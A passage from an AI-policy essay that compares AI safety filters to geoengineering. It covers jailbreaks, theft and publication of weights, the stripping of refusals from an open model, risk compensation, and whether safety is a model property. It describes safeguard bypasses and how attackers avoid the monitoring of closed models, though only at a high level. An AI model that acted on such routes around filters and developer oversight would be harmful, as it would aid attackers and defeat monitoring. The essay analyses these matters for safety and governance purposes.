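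Deleting that skill would take it away from researchers as well as attackers, whereas a developer can lift a filter for researchers alone. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry filters, while leaving the computer security filters on. Particles in the stratosphere affect everyone, just as a published model that has lost the knowledge lacks it for every user.

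The climate argument for removal over masking is weaker for AI, because dangerous capabilities can also be useful. If taking carbon dioxide out of the air were free, there would be little reason to cool the planet with reflective particles instead. But even free and perfect removal of a model's knowledge of virology would make the model less useful to vaccine researchers. The usefulness of dangerous capabilities also makes their growth harder to stop. Governments at least agree that emissions should fall, whereas AI companies compete to make their models better at coding, which also makes them better at hacking.

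### How suddenly a safeguard can fail

A safeguard can fail in at least three ways, which differ in how much they expose and for how long.

| | Jailbreak | Theft of the weights | Publication of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it exposes | Often one narrow behaviour, occasionally a wide range | Everything that refusal training doesn't still hide, and soon that too | The same |
| Who can use it | Anyone who learns the technique before the repair | The thieves, and anyone they share the copy with | Everyone with suitable hardware |
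| Does the developer know? | Often, from its records or from outside testers | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Can the developer undo it? | Usually | No | No |

A failure is a termination shock in Parker and Irvine's sense only if it is sudden, large and lasting. The June bypass of Fable 5 was sudden, but by Anthropic's account it exposed very little, and the company repaired the filters within weeks. Publishing gpt-oss was irreversible, but OpenAI's tests had found little hidden danger. GLM-5.3 comes closest to meeting all three conditions, because removing its refusals took few resources, was permanent and exposed skills near those of a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release.

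The theft of the weights of a model like Mythos 5 would also meet these conditions, but perhaps nobody would notice, because the official version would go on refusing exactly as before. If spraying stopped, temperature readings around the world would eventually show it.

Unlike uncovered warming, an uncovered capability does no damage until someone uses it. That may be why no visible wave of attacks followed GLM-5.3. An attacker needs a motive, hardware and usually some skill, and each of these requirements delays and limits the harm. Nobody knows by how much, whereas climate scientists can estimate how long the oceans will delay the warming.

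### Time to restart

Parker and Irvine's main defence of geoengineering is that operators would have months to restart it, because most of the particles would still be in the atmosphere. A filter provides no lingering protection, so once an attacker has a reliable way past it, the next request gets through.

A developer that runs its own model can withdraw the capability itself, as Anthropic did on 12 June, which is better than a slow decay. The climate equivalent would be to remove the carbon dioxide from the air in an evening and put it back when the particles were ready. Anthropic has since promised to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and to have staff monitor the main channels for reports day and night. These commitments resemble Parker and Irvine's proposal to keep spare aircraft in reserve. Neither withdrawing the capability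 nor preparing defences helps once someone else has the weights.

Parker and Irvine's other defence is to withdraw the mask slowly, over 50 years for each degree of cooling. AI companies can do something similar over months by widening access in steps while defenders repair their software. Anthropic's tiers for security professionals work this way, as did its decision to let all users of Fable 5.1 search code for flaws. A company can reverse a step that proves to be a mistake. Z.ai widened access in only one step, from a few partners to everyone.

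### When a rival model makes a mask useless

A mask can keep working and still lose its value if attackers can get similar capabilities elsewhere. Anthropic's filters still worked after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but an attacker no longer needed to get past them. Fasano and colleagues write that Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start before malicious actors had similar models, and that "those models have now arrived".

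Saxe describes the change from the attacker's side in an essay about the previous version, GLM-5.2. Using a closed model to hack meant setting up fake accounts, coaxing the model into helping, and leaving the company a record that could later reveal the attacker's methods and targets. Someone running GLM-5.2 on eight specialised chips in a warehouse has none of these problems. Saxe believes fear of exposure had been holding attackers back. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't include any measurement of the effect.

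If another country increased its emissions, geoengineering operators could offset them with a thicker layer, but Anthropic can't offset Z.ai's release by making its own filters stricter.

The filters still deny attackers the things a closed model can do that open models can't. By Z.ai's figures, Mythos 5 completed 181 exploit-building tasks in two hours and GLM-5.3 completed 105. If Mythos 5 also completed all of those 105, a perfect filter on its skills now denies attackers 76 tasks, down from 181. Closed models may have no lead left on simpler work. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. That was higher than Fable 5's score, although Fable 5's own filters may have lowered it.

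Mythos Preview had been unavailable to the public for about 20 weeks when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Whether that gave defenders enough time depends on how fast they work. In the first six and a half weeks, open-source maintainers patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 14%. If they kept patching 14% of the remaining flaws every six and a half weeks, they would have patched a little under 40% of the total by the time GLM-5.3 arrived. The true pace was probably faster, since some of the 530 reports must have been only days old when Anthropic counted. Even so, the mask seems to have given maintainers enough time to patch a large share of the flaws, but not most of them.

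A closed model may also help its open rivals catch up. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios's request for comment, and the suggestion remains unproven. If it is right, selling access to those two models shortened the period in which their safeguards could limit access to dangerous capabilities.

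### Whether trust in safeguards adds to the danger

According to the moral hazard argument about AI, developers who trust their safeguards may build or release more dangerous models than they otherwise would, and may put less effort into removing dangerous capabilities. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, deals mainly with the first effect. It suggests that training models on human ratings made them more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

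The post models a developer that chooses how capable a system to deploy, given how much safety work people have already done. In its simplest version, the developer maximises

$$e^{-C/S}\,(C+k)$$

$C$ is the system's capability, measured by its value to the developer, and $S$ is the amount of safety work. The first factor is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The second is the developer's gain from avoiding one, where $k$ is the value of a world without the system. The best choice is $C = S - k$, or no system if $S$ is less than $k$. The table shows the results for $k$ = 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 1.

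| Safety work | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Capability chosen, limit of 1 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1 | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 1 | 90% |

If the developer can always gain from more capability, each increase in safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, because the developer adds enough capability to more than offset it. If those gains have a limit, safety work raises the risk until the developer reaches that limit, and lowers it afterwards. The post uses aviation as an example. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer planes would crash. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, more safety work greatly reduced the risk of each flight.

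So a rational developer could offset a safeguard completely, but the model is not evidence that any developer does. The post's author expects the offset to be partial in most cases. One reader objected that the effect requires developers who are already holding back for safety, and saw little sign of that in AI. The objection was reasonable then but is weaker now, because in 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and OpenAI paused some of its training. There is now some restraint that better safeguards could weaken.

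*AI Safety* (2024) makes a more extreme argument, using the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk improves her grip and lets her climb higher, so she falls further. Similarly, a safety measure that delays an AI system's first failure until the system is more powerful could make that failure worse. The potential harm grows during the delay, as hidden warming does under geoengineering. The argument is sound if the failure is certain to come and nothing improves in the meantime. But if people use the delay to repair software, a later failure may do less damage than an early one.

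The evidence for risk compensation in other fields is mixed. *Notes on risk compensation* cites a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, which found that drivers largely cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. It also cites especially strong evidence from NASCAR racing, but acknowledges that many studies in other fields found little or no effect. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) adds research linking helmet rules in youth ice hockey to rougher play. It applies the theory to how AI models behave after safety training, so it provides little evidence about the companies that make them.

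*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a tool for exploring trade-offs between safety and performance, notes that competition often exaggerates risk compensation, though worrying risk compensation can occur without it. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds in a formal model that a race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser affects safety, and attributes this to moral hazard. A trailing developer that publishes its weights can greatly affect safety.

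Competition could also make trust in safeguards irrelevant to whether companies release dangerous models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a development race often chose the faster, unsafe option, even in the version with the highest risk to themselves. If real companies behave like this, they will release dangerous models with or without good safeguards, so better safeguards will simply reduce the harm.

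The record of actual releases is open to interpretation. Axios observed that in under three months, Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public model. That could reflect overconfidence or successful work on safeguards during that time.

Statements of motive are better evidence. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said it hoped to offer such capabilities to everyone, provided it first developed strong enough safeguards. *Anthropic Offers Mythos Upgrade for Cyber Partners and a ‘Safe’ Version* (2026) quotes the company, shortly before the launch of Fable 5, as "working as quickly as we can" towards a safe general release. At the launch, Anthropic said it had accepted overly broad filters to release the model sooner. OpenAI's rules also allow a highly capable model to be released if it has adequate safeguards.

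These companies therefore do release models that they would hold back without safeguards, and they say so openly. For this to be a moral hazard, they would also have to trust the safeguards more than is warranted, or total danger would have to rise as a result. Neither follows from a policy of waiting until the filters are good enough.

There is less evidence about whether removal is being neglected. Anthropic doubled its safeguards staff before the launch by moving people from other teams, and has not said which ones. If they had been working on removal, the filters took staff away from that work. But the company has also published research on data filtering and removable modules. Trust in removal can also cause complacency, which O'Brien feared when companies began to treat data filtering as a robust solution.

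No study appears to have measured how far trust in safeguards changes what AI developers build or release. *Notes on risk compensation* reports no known study and asks readers to point out any. The effect would be difficult to measure because a developer may respond to better safeguards only after a long lag, and the few companies that matter make these decisions in private.

Another writer on the same forum wants to delay geoengineering research, partly because it might weaken emission cuts, but has said that AI safety research is not analogous. The writer's reasons were that very advanced AI might arrive within 20 years and that safety research seemed to have minimal downsides. The urgency is a real difference, but the claim about downsides is a guess about an effect that nobody has measured.

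### Safety as a property of the whole system

A stronger defence of masking than the hope that nobody will break the mask is that no model can be made impossible to misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trying to make a model nobody can misuse is like trying to make a computer nobody can misuse. For example, a phishing email, which tricks people into visiting a malicious web page, can read like any other email. The harmful content is on the web page, which isn't part of the model's input, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails at all.

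If that is right, a safeguard that leaves a capability in place is not seriously flawed, because much of what attackers use is ordinary skill. The main defences would then belong where attacks arrive, in email scanners and lists of malicious websites. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. The Collective Intelligence Project's essay *The AI Safety Paradox* goes further and suggests that companies that attend only to the safety of single models may make the surrounding conditions less safe.

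A filter on a closed model fits this view well. It keeps the capability available to people who need it and gives defenders time to strengthen other defenses. Narayanan and Kapoor also see an advantage in the developer's records. Deciding whether one request is malicious is hard, but an analyst who can review hundreds of requests from the same account has much more evidence. The prospect of suspension or prosecution may also deter some attackers.

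They also point out that a developer may prefer not to look for kinds of misuse it can't prevent, because if it finds one, it has to admit to releasing the model anyway. They therefore want outsiders to lead the tests for such misuse. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss shows that a developer can resist this incentive.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures do belong inside the model. Open weights give the clearest reason, because safeguards outside the model protect people only while somebody controls the system running it, and a user who downloads GLM-5.3 gets the weights without the rest of Z.ai's system.

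Developers and potential victims share control of the system, and publishing the weights removes only the developer's share. Potential victims keep their own defences. An email scanner works equally well whichever model wrote the email, and a patched browser resists an exploit from a model stripped of its safety training as well as one from a closed model.

The remaining protection then depends on how well the potential victims can defend themselves. A large bank can repair its software quickly and watch its network, while a small hospital often can't. In biology, the potential victims are whole populations. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay suggested better ventilation in buildings and preparation for pandemics, which would be worth having even without AI. But open models trail closed ones by only a few months, and these measures take far longer than that to put in place.

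In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor thought that open and closed releases might not differ much in safety. They judged that open models posed little marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws, and recommended assessing marginal risk separately for each kind of misuse. Anthropic and CAISI have since assessed GLM-5.3 this way, and their results no longer support the 2024 judgement about software flaws.
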